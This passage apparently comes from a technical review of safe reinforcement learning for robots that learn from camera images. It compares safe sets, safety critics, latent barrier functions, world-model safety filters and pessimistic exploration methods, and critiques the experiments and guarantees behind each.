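Wilcox and colleagues tested LS3 on three simulated tasks with ten random seeds each, using images as input and counting successes and violations during training. In the first task, a point had to move around an obstacle to a goal. In Reacher, a two-joint arm had to reach a target without entering a forbidden zone. In sequential pushing, a robot had to push three blocks across a table without pushing any off.

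For each of the first two tasks, the recordings contained 50 successful attempts and 50 that violated the constraint. For sequential pushing, they contained 500 successful attempts and 300 that were random or violated the constraint.

One comparison method learned from the demonstrations and then by trial and error, with a penalty for constraint violations. Another added Recovery RL's safety critic and recovery policy to the same algorithm. Removing the safe-set condition from LS3 shows how much that condition contributes.

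| Method | Reacher, success | Reacher, violations | Pushing, success | Pushing, violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 50.2% | 14.6% | 42.5% | 3.3% |
| Recovery RL | 47.3% | 14.2% | 46.6% | 5.4% |
| LS3 without the safe set | 73.6% | 24.7% | 36.6% | 12.2% |
| LS3 | 87.0% | 10.2% | 64.8% | 10.7% |

In the navigation task, LS3 succeeded in 98.8% of episodes and violated the constraint in 0.5%. Without the safe set, the figures were 81.8% and 1.9%.

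The safe set clearly helped the robot complete its tasks. It also more than halved violations in navigation and Reacher, but in sequential pushing the reduction from 12.2% to 10.7% is well within the variation between runs. LS3's advantage of 4 percentage points over Recovery RL in Reacher violations is also uncertain, since it is about one standard error.

In the physical experiment, a da Vinci surgical robot had to guide the end of a cable to a target without the cable or the arm touching an obstacle. The methods received a mask of the cable's pixels, which is easier to interpret than a raw image. The robot learned from 420 successful demonstrations and 150 partly random attempts. Over three seeds, LS3 soon completed the task faster than the demonstrations. It also violated the constraint less often than the penalty method or Recovery RL, neither of which learned the task. Wilcox and colleagues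 report these rates only in graphs.

### Why the violation counts are hard to compare

In sequential pushing, LS3 succeeded more often than Recovery RL but violated the constraint about twice as often. Wilcox and colleagues explain that the other methods spent less time near forbidden states because they were worse at the task.

Suppose one cart reaches the box in all of its 100 episodes and hits it in 10. Another gets lost in 70 episodes, reaches the box in 30 and hits it in 6. The second cart has fewer collisions, but it hits the box in 20% of its encounters, compared with 10% for the first.

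The published numbers don't show that this happened with the blocks. Recovery RL succeeded 72% as often as LS3 but had half as many violations. The penalty method had 12.9 successes per violation, Recovery RL had 8.6 and LS3 had 6.1, so LS3 looks worse even after accounting for how often each method succeeded. The explanation could still be right if Recovery RL spent less than half as much time near the edge of the table as LS3, but Wilcox and colleagues did not measure this, nor did they count violations per approach to a hazard, which would have settled the matter.

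Recovery RL's settings make the comparison harder to interpret. Wilcox and colleagues tried three or four combinations of discount and risk threshold for each simulated task and reported the best run. For sequential pushing, they used a discount of 0.75 and a threshold of 0.7. An accurate critic would estimate the risk as 0.75 one step before a certain violation and 0.56 two steps before, so the recovery policy would take over only at the last step.

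In Reacher and cable routing, the discount was 0.55 and the threshold for handing control to the recovery policy was 0.7. Even when a violation on the next step is certain, the estimated risk is only 0.55, so an accurate critic would never hand over control. Thananjeyan and colleagues had used the same discount on their surgical robot, but with a threshold of 0.05. The high threshold may be why Recovery RL and the penalty method had nearly identical results in Reacher. The experiments are good evidence that past successes help a robot learn a long task, but weak evidence that a safe set prevents more violations than a recovery policy that takes over in time.

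### A safety critic on a stochastic latent state

LS3's encoder learns only to reconstruct images, so it can leave a small hazard out of its encoding. Safe SLAC, the 2022 method that combines memory with safety labels, is more likely to include it because its latent model also learns to predict the safety cost.

The latent state in Safe SLAC is stochastic, which means that the model infers a probability distribution rather than a single list of numbers. The safety critic receives a sample from this distribution, made up of two parts with 32 and 200 numbers. The policy learns to minimise

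λ · (estimated cost) − (estimated reward) − (a bonus for varied actions)

Hogewind and colleagues first adjusted λ, the weight on safety, using the critic's estimates, but errors in those estimates prevented the robot from learning safe policies. They now compare the actual cost of each training episode with the limit of 25. As with other learned weights, λ rises only after the robot exceeds the limit. The robot also takes 60,000 steps of random actions before training starts, to collect data for the latent model.

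They tested the method on six Safety Gym tasks, in which simulated robots move to a goal or push a box among hazards. The robots saw only first-person images of 64 by 64 pixels. Over three seeds, the policies stayed within the budget in test episodes on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, a four-legged robot earned a lot of reward but slightly exceeded the budget. Making λ change three times as fast made the robot safer but reduced its reward.

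The box-pushing policy was safe but hardly learned the task, because the box blocks the camera while the robot pushes it. Robots with other sensors did much better. Safe SLAC often earned more reward than LAMBDA, an earlier method that plans for the worst of several learned models. Safe SLAC also trained faster, taking 10 hours and 14 minutes for a million steps on one task, while LAMBDA took 13 hours and 20 minutes.

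Safe SLAC has no set of states known to be safe. It treats a state that was not in the critic's training data as acceptable if its estimated cost is low, and the robot has no backup if the estimate is wrong.

### A latent barrier at every step

A budget of 25 also lets a robot spend 25 steps of every episode inside a hazard. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations*, try to prevent each of those steps. They train a function *B* that is positive for safe latent states and negative for unsafe ones, and that also satisfies

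*B*(next) − *B*(now) + α *B*(next) > 0

If α is a positive constant, this is the same as *B*(next) > *B*(now)/(1 + α). With α = 0.5, a cart at *B* = 0.6 must stay above 0.4 on the next step, then above 0.27. It can keep approaching the box, but only more and more slowly, and *B* never reaches zero. If the cart is already in a forbidden state with *B* = −0.6, the next value must be above −0.4, so the cart has to move back toward the safe states.

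In control theory, a function like this is called a barrier function, and it can be used to prove that a system with known dynamics stays safe. Zhan and colleagues call theirs "barrier-like" because it doesn't prove safety. It relies on another network to classify latent states as safe or unsafe, and that network can be wrong. The condition also concerns the expected next state, which can look safe even when some of the possible next states aren't. If the cart stops a metre from the wall half the time and hits it the other half, its expected position is half a metre from the wall, which looks safe. In practice, they add randomness to the predicted state, which should make such cases less likely to be missed.

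The method trains *B* and the policy together on trajectories imagined by the world model. Each violation of the three requirements adds a penalty, which the policy learns to avoid through its choice of actions. The method does not block an unsafe action when the robot is about to take it.

Zhan and colleagues used the same six Safety Gym tasks, with images as input and a million training steps for most tasks. Their final policies had lower costs than those of Safe SLAC and LAMBDA on all six. Costs during training were also lower on all except PointGoal2, a navigation task. The reward was usually similar or better, although the methods that learn a model from images again failed at box pushing. The paper gives these results as graphs.

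Some of the advantage comes from the methods' different aims. Safe SLAC's designers set a budget of 25 and consider using most of it a strength, while Zhan and colleagues try to reduce violations to zero. Running Safe SLAC with a much smaller budget would have shown whether the barrier itself produces the advantage. Zhan and colleagues also say that violations are unavoidable in their setting, because the robot has a single forward camera and no prior knowledge of the hazards.

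### What recent work has kept

Recent methods still estimate progress and safety separately, as LS3's classifiers do. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains vision-language-action models on trajectories imagined by a world model, using one learned signal for task progress and another for safety. On a physical robot, it had the best average results of the methods compared, both for success and for success without a violation.

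Other methods estimate the safe set differently. *V-MORALS* (2026) uses a latent space learned from images to estimate regions of attraction, the sets of starting states from which a controller reaches a particular final state. Barrier functions and classifiers on latent states remain common. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) combines latent planning with probabilistic limits on violations.

The closest relative of LS3 is a method for imitation. Sun and Song (2025), in *Latent Policy Barrier*, treat the states in expert demonstrations as the safe set. They measure how far the current latent state *z* is from the nearest demonstrated one:

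distance = ‖*z* − *z*_nearest‖²

If the distance exceeds a threshold, the method uses a dynamics model to predict where the planned actions lead, then adjusts them to bring the predicted state closer to the demonstrations. Wilcox and colleagues had used a classifier partly because searching all stored states takes longer as their number grows. Sun and Song searched the stored states instead, but their robots had relatively few demonstrations.

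In simulated tasks with camera images, the finished policies' success rate rose from 68% to 85% on Transport and from 27% to 39% on Tool Hang. Retraining the policy on its own successful attempts as well as the demonstrations gave 79% and 29%, so some of the gain didn't require a safe set. The results don't include how often constraints were violated. The dynamics model also needs recordings of half-trained policies, including their failures. Collecting these is harmless in simulation but could damage a physical robot.

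### The cost of staying near past successes

LS3 improves a known solution but can miss a better one. Suppose all the demonstrations pass the box on the left, and a much shorter route on the right crosses 12 steps of unfamiliar corridor. With *H* = 5, the cart can start along the right-hand route, but after a few steps every plan that continues ends outside the safe set. Plans that turn back still end inside it, so the cart turns back.

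The robot could extend the safe set to the right through a series of short detours, but each one would delay its arrival at the door. The planner chooses the plan with the highest expected reward, so it is unlikely to include them. Wilcox and colleagues deliberately made the set grow where this helps with the task, rather than evenly in all directions, which saves time if the demonstrations already follow roughly the right route.

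Setting the set's threshold, δ_S, wrongly may also keep the robot from exploring. In sequential pushing, higher thresholds generally led to more successes, but at very high ones the robot sought out states where the classifier's score happened to be highest instead of doing the task.

Filters that rely on a backup manoeuvre also reject some safe actions, and they reject more when the designer wants to be more certain of catching unsafe ones. In the maze of Mootz and colleagues, the filter with the separate encoder rejected 4% of safe actions when it was allowed to accept up to 20% of unsafe ones. It rejected 16% at a limit of 2%, and 28% at a limit of 0.2%. With the 2% limit, of the episodes with a reachable goal, the ball braked at least once in 57% and neither reached the goal nor touched anything in 22%.

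*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of the missed route. Its method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy that is already safe, for instance one from a simulator, and uses it as a fallback. Before each action, SOOPER adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost if the robot takes the action and then switches to the fallback. If the total is below the budget, the robot may take the action.

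Suppose the budget is 10 and the cart has used 4. If it turned right, the fallback would probably use another 4. The model has little data from that side of the corridor, so the method adds 3 for uncertainty. Ignoring discounting, the total is 11, so the fallback takes over. Once the cart has collected more data there and the addition has shrunk to 1, the total is 9 and the cart may turn right. The estimate assumes that the fallback acts after the turn, so unlike an ordinary safety critic's estimate, it doesn't become outdated when the learning policy changes.

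To encourage exploration, SOOPER adds a reward for actions whose results the model cannot predict well. This makes the detours to the right worthwhile even before the cart has learned that the route is shorter. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) also expands outward from a known safe start, but it keeps two sets of states. The robot moves only within the pessimistic set, while the larger, optimistic set helps it decide where to explore.

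Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER stays within the budget throughout training with high probability and approaches the best safe policy. The proof assumes that the fallback is safe and that the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. On a small physical race car that had to get past three tyres to reach a goal, the method roughly doubled the fallback's reward and kept the average cost within the limit throughout training, over five seeds. The car's position came from motion capture rather than a camera.

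SOOPER's only test with images was a simulated task in which a cart had to swing a pole upright while staying on a permitted stretch of track. SOOPER stayed within the limit there too and came close to the best possible reward. Its image encoder came from a policy already trained on the same task with altered physics, so SOOPER did not have to learn to interpret the images from scratch.

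## When the robot's model of the world is wrong

LS3 and SOOPER both use a learned model to predict where an action leads. Researchers have also used world models to train safety filters that can work with any policy, or even with a person steering the robot remotely. These filters depend on the model's predictions, which can be wrong about the very events the filters have to prevent.

### How a filter learns from imagined futures

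The designer first trains a world model and a margin function ℓ on recorded images and actions, with labels that mark visible failures. The margin function is positive for safe latent states and negative for failures. The filter then learns from imagined futures, which are sequences of latent states that the world model predicts, so this stage causes no real collisions.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, train a value function *V* with the recursion

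V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_a V(z′) }

where *z*′ is the latent state that follows if the robot takes action *a* in state *z*. V(*z*) is the lowest margin the robot will reach from now on if it always acts as safely as possible. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable. In control theory, this calculation is called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis.

Suppose the margin is the cart's distance from the box in metres, and a collision counts as −0.2. The cart is half a metre away, so ℓ is 0.5. If hard braking would stop it 10 cm from the box, V is 0.1. If it is going too fast to stop in time, V is already −0.2.

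When a policy proposes an action, the filter predicts the next latent state and looks up its value. If the value is above a small threshold, the robot executes the action. Otherwise, a fallback policy chooses the action with the highest value.

A safety critic estimates the discounted probability of a violation if the robot continues with its current policy. V is defined for the safest possible actions instead, so it doesn't become outdated when the policy changes. It also depends only on the worst moment along the path, so ten near misses count no more than the closest one alone.

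But V can hide a risk that depends on chance, because it measures an average margin rather than a probability. Suppose that braking leaves the cart 0.3 metres from the box 90% of the time, but the cart skids into the box the other 10%. The average margin is 0.25, so the filter allows the approach, although an accurate critic without a discount would estimate a 10% risk. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their recursion uses expected values and doesn't account for this kind of randomness.

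Training also requires a discount γ, which changes the recursion to

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max_a V(z′) }

If ℓ is 1 in safe states and −1 in failures, a state *n* steps before an unavoidable failure has the value 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.85, this value is negative only within four steps of the failure, so the filter would give only four steps of warning. Seo and colleagues raise γ from 0.85 to 0.9999 during training for their robot arm. With γ = 0.9999, the value is already negative more than 6,900 steps before the failure.

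### A car that jumps back to safety

Seo and colleagues illustrate the main weakness of these filters with a simulated car that has to avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle. The world model learns from images of the car, but none of its training data show the car inside the rectangle. The model predicts that if the car drives in, it will suddenly jump to a safe position outside. This predicted future contains no failure, so its value is high and the filter allows the action.

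The model makes this error because it tends to predict latent states like those in its training data, even when the action leads to a state unlike them. Checking whether the predicted state looks familiar therefore doesn't help much. In a related test, where the training data contained no failures, a filter with such a check wrongly accepted 44% of unsafe states. Checking the current state and the action together reduced this to 12%.

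### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

Seo and colleagues' method, UNISafe, measures how uncertain the world model's predictions are. It trains an ensemble of five or ten small networks to predict the world model's next latent state. Each network predicts an average and a spread, which represents noise. UNISafe then measures how much the networks' predictions differ, taking their spreads into account.

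For two networks that predict a single number, with averages Δ apart and the same standard deviation σ, the formula becomes

u = −ln( ½ (1 + e^(−Δ²/(4σ²))) )

Suppose the networks' predictions of the cart's next position are 10 cm apart. Then *u* is 0.12 if each network predicts random variation of 10 cm, and 0.69 if each predicts only 2 cm. The second case is stronger evidence of missing knowledge, because 2 cm of noise can't explain a 10 cm difference.

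If *u* exceeds a threshold ε, UNISafe treats the predicted state as a failure. It replaces the margin in the recursion with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. The recursion carries this penalty back to earlier states, so the filter also learns to avoid actions that would later force the robot into unfamiliar situations.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold with conformal calibration, using recordings similar to the training data. For the physical arm, they found the uncertainty that each of 30 recordings exceeded in only 10% of its steps, and used the 28th smallest of these values as the threshold. A new recording of the same kind should then have at least a 90% chance of staying below the threshold in at least 90% of its steps. Like the thresholds that Lee and Har set from successful attempts, this one limits false alarms but doesn't limit how many dangers are missed.

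In the test without recorded failures, UNISafe accepted 5% of unsafe states. Raising the threshold by 0.3 increased this to 56%, so safety depends heavily on calibrating the threshold well.

Another test used 1,000 expert drives that avoided a circular obstacle. With 50 random drives added, some of which hit the obstacle, UNISafe accepted 5% of unsafe states, while LatentSafe, an earlier filter without the uncertainty term, accepted 30%. With 500 random drives, both filters reached a balanced accuracy of 97%. The uncertainty term therefore helps most when the robot has few examples of violations.

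During training, the method also used the simulated car's true position to switch off the penalty outside the mapped area, where driving was safe but unfamiliar. A real robot would not have this information.

### Pulling blocks from a tower

Seo and colleagues then simulated a robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The filters received images from two cameras and measurements of the arm's position. They checked the actions of a finished policy from 1,000 random starting positions:

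| Filter | Success without failure | Failure | Neither | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe without separating out noise | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate but replaced more than a third of the actions. The version that didn't separate noise from missing knowledge failed slightly less often. Its main drawback was that it left many more attempts unfinished.

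LatentSafe increased failures from 44% to 51% when used with a second policy, which had learned from demonstrations. A filter can evidently do harm if its fallback relies on wrong predictions. UNISafe reduced failures to 15%, but 28% of attempts ended without success or failure.

Seo and colleagues also trained a policy on recorded data, with a penalty for uncertain predictions. The policy failed in 63% of attempts without a filter and in 26% with the UNISafe filter. As with Recovery RL, a separate safety mechanism worked better than a penalty alone.

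In the physical experiment, a robot arm had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and put it on top. The world model learned from 720 recordings, 90 of which showed failures. Seo and colleagues then replayed the actions from 50 attempts in which the tower had collapsed. It collapsed again in 82% of the replays with LatentSafe and in 8% with UNISafe. This test measures how well a filter stops known mistakes, but not how often it interferes with good attempts. A person steering the arm could still tilt and pull the block freely, but Seo and colleagues report this only as a demonstration.

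The fallback action can also lead to an unfamiliar state, so Seo and colleagues propose that the robot stop and ask for help if the uncertainty of that action is above the threshold too. In their demonstrations, the robot continued when the target block had a different colour but stopped when the scene looked very different from the training images.

In all these tests, UNISafe filtered replayed actions or actions chosen by a finished policy or a human operator. None of the tests used it while a policy was learning by trial and error. That would be a harder test, because a learning policy tends to find the actions that a filter wrongly accepts, as it does with a safety critic.

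### When all the networks make the same mistake

Suppose somebody has mopped the corridor and the wet floor looks dry. Every network in the ensemble learned from drives on a dry floor, so they all predict the same stopping distance, which is too short. Their disagreement therefore stays low.

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) reproduced this problem with a simulated car. In one area of the map, the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. UNISafe's uncertainty stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

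The car also crashed with ACoFi, another recent filter. ACoFi becomes more cautious when its value function differs from the target used to train it. But both come from the same world model, so they can match even when the model is wrong.

Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what happens next. After every step, the encoder infers the actual latent state *z* from the new image, and the filter measures its distance from the predicted state *ẑ*:

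e = ‖z − ẑ‖

The filter uses recent errors to choose a radius *r*. It then judges the next action by the worst value within that distance of the predicted state:

V_worst = min{ V(z) : ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ r }

Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.3, the threshold is 0.15, and the value falls by 0.1 for every 0.1 of distance in the worst direction. With a radius of 0.1, the worst value is 0.2, so the cart may continue. If the cart starts to skid and the radius grows to 0.4, the worst value is −0.1, so the fallback takes over.

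Cao and Bansal set the radius with adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method that adjusts the radius based on whether it was too small in earlier steps. They aim for a radius that is too small in 20% of steps. The method starts with α = 0.2 and chooses the radius so that a share α of past errors exceed it. Whenever a new error exceeds the radius, α falls by 0.04, which makes the next radius larger. Otherwise, α rises by 0.01. These changes balance when one error in five exceeds the radius.

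If five errors in a row exceed the radius, α falls from 0.2 to 0 and the radius rises to a fixed maximum. At the physical robot's rate of 15 steps per second, five steps take a third of a second, and a cart at 1.6 m/s would travel 53 cm in that time. The filter also uses the maximum radius at the start of a run, when it has few errors to learn from.

The radius needs a maximum because a very large one would include physically impossible latent states. But Cao and Bansal set that maximum from errors in ordinary recordings, so if a change in the surroundings causes much larger errors, the filter cannot extend its search to match them.

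### Results with wrong predictions

In the car simulation, the prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the fast area. The filter then intervened early enough to steer around the obstacle.

Cao and Bansal also simulated a robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. They tested it with the world model's ordinary errors, then made the predictions worse by changing the length of a time step or delaying the camera images. Their graphs show that with ordinary errors, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the other methods'. With the added errors, their filter had the highest success rate, but UNISafe had fewer failures. UNISafe often stopped the arm from finishing because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar.

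On a physical arm, the task was to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 successful and 20 failed attempts under each of three conditions, with each of four filters, which makes 480 runs:

| Condition | Failed attempts that the filters rescued |
|---|---|
| Familiar movements | Many with every filter |
| Sudden, forceful throw | Many with the new filter and UNISafe, few with LatentSafe and ACoFi |
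| Camera images delayed by ten steps | Many with the new filter, at most half as many with any other |

The new filter took 40 milliseconds per step, about twice as long as the others but well within the 67 milliseconds available. Each condition had only 20 failed attempts, so small differences would mean little, but the reported differences under delayed images are large.

As with UNISafe, the experiments used finished policies and replays rather than a policy that was still learning. The filter also cannot react until a prediction has been wrong. If the cart first touches the wet patch 20 cm from the box, the filter may detect the error too late.

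Prediction errors also can't reveal a danger that the encoder leaves out, as in the two-number system described earlier. The encoder in this method uses the prediction to encode the new image, so comparing the prediction with the encoded image is not a completely independent check.

### What conformal inference guarantees

Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. For a run of *T* steps, with a probability of at least 1 − α_cal,

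share of steps with an error above the radius ≤ α + α_traj + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (Tλ)

Here α is the target of 20%, and λ = 0.05 sets how fast the method adapts. The other two constants, both 25% in the physical experiment, come from calibrating the maximum radius.

With these settings, the last term is 17/*T*. For a run of 100 steps, the limit is 20% + 25% + 17%, or 62%. The proof therefore guarantees, with at least 75% probability, that the radius is large enough in at least 38 of the 100 steps. Even in a very long run, the guaranteed share approaches only 55%. The filter may do much better in practice than the theorem guarantees.

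The guarantee also covers the prediction error rather than safety. The steps where the radius is too small could be the ones just before a collision. Even if the radius is large enough, the value function can be wrong about the states inside it, or the search can miss the worst of them.

The theorem also assumes that new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration recordings. The filter's own interventions can break this assumption if those recordings contain no similar recovery movements. Cao and Bansal acknowledge this and state that the method does not formally guarantee safety.

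### Showing the filter what to avoid

A filter can also fail because the designer's definition of a violation no longer fits the task. Someone might want the cart to stay out of one corner today and a different one tomorrow. The filters described so far would need new labels and more training for each new rule.

Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, let a user show the filter an image of the situation to avoid. The filter encodes this image as a latent state *z*_c and uses the margin

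ℓ(z; z_c) = −similarity(z, z_c)

A state counts as a failure if it is too similar to the image of a forbidden state, on a scale from −1 to 1. During training, the method picks random images from the world model's data as forbidden states, so the value function learns to handle many different rules.

Comparing the world model's latent states directly works poorly, because similar states can differ in the relevant feature. Agrawal and colleagues therefore train another network, called a projector, to extract such features. In a simulation with a car, these were the car's coordinates. The filter accepted 8% of unsafe states with the projector and 48% without it. A filter trained for one fixed obstacle accepted 4%.

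A user can resize the forbidden region by changing the similarity threshold, without retraining the filter. Agrawal and colleagues calibrated the threshold for distances of 30, 40 and 50 cm in the simulation. The car's average closest approach was 38, 48 and 57 cm respectively. These averages were all outside the forbidden region, but the car still entered it in 8% to 12% of runs.

The physical experiment used one camera and a robot arm that swept small objects across a table. Agrawal and colleagues replayed 30 movements that pushed objects towards a forbidden area. Their filter kept the objects at the required distance more reliably than three separate filters, each trained for a fixed area. It seems to have let objects into the forbidden area less than 2% of the time, although the paper describes the distances the wrong way round when reporting this. The filter also recognised a forbidden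 area between two of the fixed ones, which none of the separate filters could do.

An image doesn't show which of its features makes the situation unsafe. If a user provides a photograph of spilled sweets in a corner, the projector has to infer whether the rule concerns the sweets, the corner or the lighting. Here, the projector had learned from labelled positions, so the rule could only be about positions. Agrawal and colleagues also limit their method to images seen during the world model's training, and they calibrate the similarity measure rather than the value function. They tested the method on a simulated car, a human operator's movements and replays, but not while a policy was learning.

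### Pessimism during learning

Treating unfamiliar states as failures makes sense for a finished policy, but a robot that is still learning has to visit some of them to collect data.

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, present a method that looks for uncertainty while limiting the cost of finding it. ActSafe keeps a set of plausible models, all of which fit the data so far. It allows a policy only if its expected cost stays within the budget under the worst of these models. Among the allowed policies, it chooses the one whose path has the most uncertain results:

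maximise total uncertainty along the path, subject to max_f J_c(π, f) ≤ d

J_c(π, *f*) is the expected cost per episode of policy π if model *f* is correct, and *d* is the budget.

Suppose five models predict 3, 4, 4, 5 and 9 constraint violations on a route past the box, and the limit is 8. The average is 5, but the cart is not allowed to take the route because one model predicts 9. It can still practise on nearby routes where all five predictions are within the limit. If the data from those routes change the predictions to 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, the cart can take the route past the box.

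After a fixed number of exploration episodes, ActSafe starts to maximise the task reward under the same limit on cost. Without the exploration phase, the robot might never learn enough about a better route to be allowed to use it.

### What ActSafe's proof assumes

As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, ActSafe's policy has an expected cost within the budget in every episode, including during learning. The central step of the proof is that if the correct model is in the plausible set, the highest predicted cost is at least as high as the true expected cost. Keeping the highest prediction within the budget therefore keeps the true expected cost within it.

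The proof requires several assumptions to ensure that the correct model is in the set and that the robot can start safely:

| Assumption | What it means for the cart |
|---|---|
| Motion and costs change smoothly | A slightly different steering angle changes the path and the cost only slightly |
| The motion has limited complexity | Measurements at one speed and position restrict what can happen at similar ones |
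| The noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step | Bumps in the floor affect the cart at random, without a pattern |
| At least one safe policy is available at the start | The designer already has a way of driving that stays within the budget |

Collisions fit poorly with the first assumption because the violation indicator jumps from 0 to 1 on contact, so a tiny change in position can change the cost by its full amount. A designer could use a cost that rises gradually near the box, but the guarantee would then apply to that cost rather than to the violation indicator.

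Even if all the assumptions hold, the guarantee limits only the expected cost, so individual episodes can still contain violations.

As and colleagues also prove that ActSafe finds a policy nearly as good as the best one it can reach by exploring safely. Their bound on the number of exploration episodes grows with at least the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64. This bound is for the worst case, but their simple experiments needed only ten episodes.

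Those experiments simulated a pendulum and a cart with a pole, using exact state measurements. ActSafe modelled the motion with Gaussian processes, statistical models that fit the theory closely. It violated no constraints during learning, while a version that used only the average prediction and an exploration method without a safety limit both violated them. ActSafe earned somewhat less reward than either.

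### ActSafe with camera images

For images, As and colleagues replace the Gaussian processes with an ensemble of world models. They tested this version in Safety Gym with ten random seeds. During learning, it had much lower costs than earlier methods, including LAMBDA, but slightly less reward than LAMBDA.

The comparison of unsafe behaviour starts after 200,000 steps of practice, during which the robot is not penalised for it. As et al. point out that this is less than 5% of the total data. But a physical robot taking 15 steps per second would drive for 3.7 hours with no safety limit, unless a person supervised it.

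The guarantee does not cover these experiments. It assumes that the robot has access to the full state, but a camera shows only part of it. A handful of neural networks also may not include the correct model. If they are all wrong about a wet floor in the same way, the worst prediction can still be too optimistic. The guarantee also requires a safe starting policy, and the experiments use unrestricted practice instead.

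As and colleagues also tested whether exploration helped when the robot received a reward only for completing its task. In three image-based navigation tasks, ActSafe did much better than a version that pursued only this reward. ActSafe exceeded the safety limit once, in one task.

### SOOPER's guarantee

For SOOPER, Wendl and colleagues make nearly the same assumptions about smoothness, complexity and noise. They replace the set of safe starting policies with one cautious fallback policy, which must satisfy the constraint under every model the designer initially considers plausible. They also limit how much cost the fallback may incur when it starts from other states, since SOOPER may hand control to it in any state.

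The guarantee follows from SOOPER's budget check, which allows an action only if the robot could then switch to the fallback and finish the episode with an expected total cost within the budget.

The theory requires a large allowance for uncertainty. SOOPER adds λσ to the predicted cost of each step, where σ measures the uncertainty about the next state and

λ = C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √*n*) β / σ_noise

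*C* is at least the maximum cost per step, *n* is the number of values that describe the state, and β sets the width of the range of plausible models. With *C* = 1, γ = 0.99, *n* = 4, β = 2 and a noise level of 0.1, λ is 5,940. An uncertainty of 0.001 would then add about 6 to the cost of a step, so with a budget of 10 the cart could hardly explore. A smaller allowance would make exploration easier, but the proof would no longer apply.

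SOOPER also uses the fallback to improve the learning policy. In the world model's imagined episodes, the robot can try unsafe actions without causing damage. When an action would trigger the fallback, the imagined episode ends and the policy receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback would earn from there. Suppose each step earns a reward of −1. If the cart triggers the fallback after 5 steps and the fallback needs another 30 to reach the door, the total is −35. Another route that reaches the door in 20 steps without triggering the fallback has a total of −20, so the policy learns to prefer it.

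Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER during learning, mostly without camera images. In five simulated tasks where the fallback had learned under different physics, SOOPER was the only method that stayed within the limit throughout learning on every task. They estimated each cost by averaging over 128 episodes. The guarantee also covers average cost, but an average does not show that every episode was safe.

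The cart-and-pole experiment with images used three successive greyscale frames, which show speed as well as position. The theorem still doesn't cover the experiment, because SOOPER predicted the encoder's outputs with an ensemble of neural networks, and nothing ensures that these predictions include the true motion.
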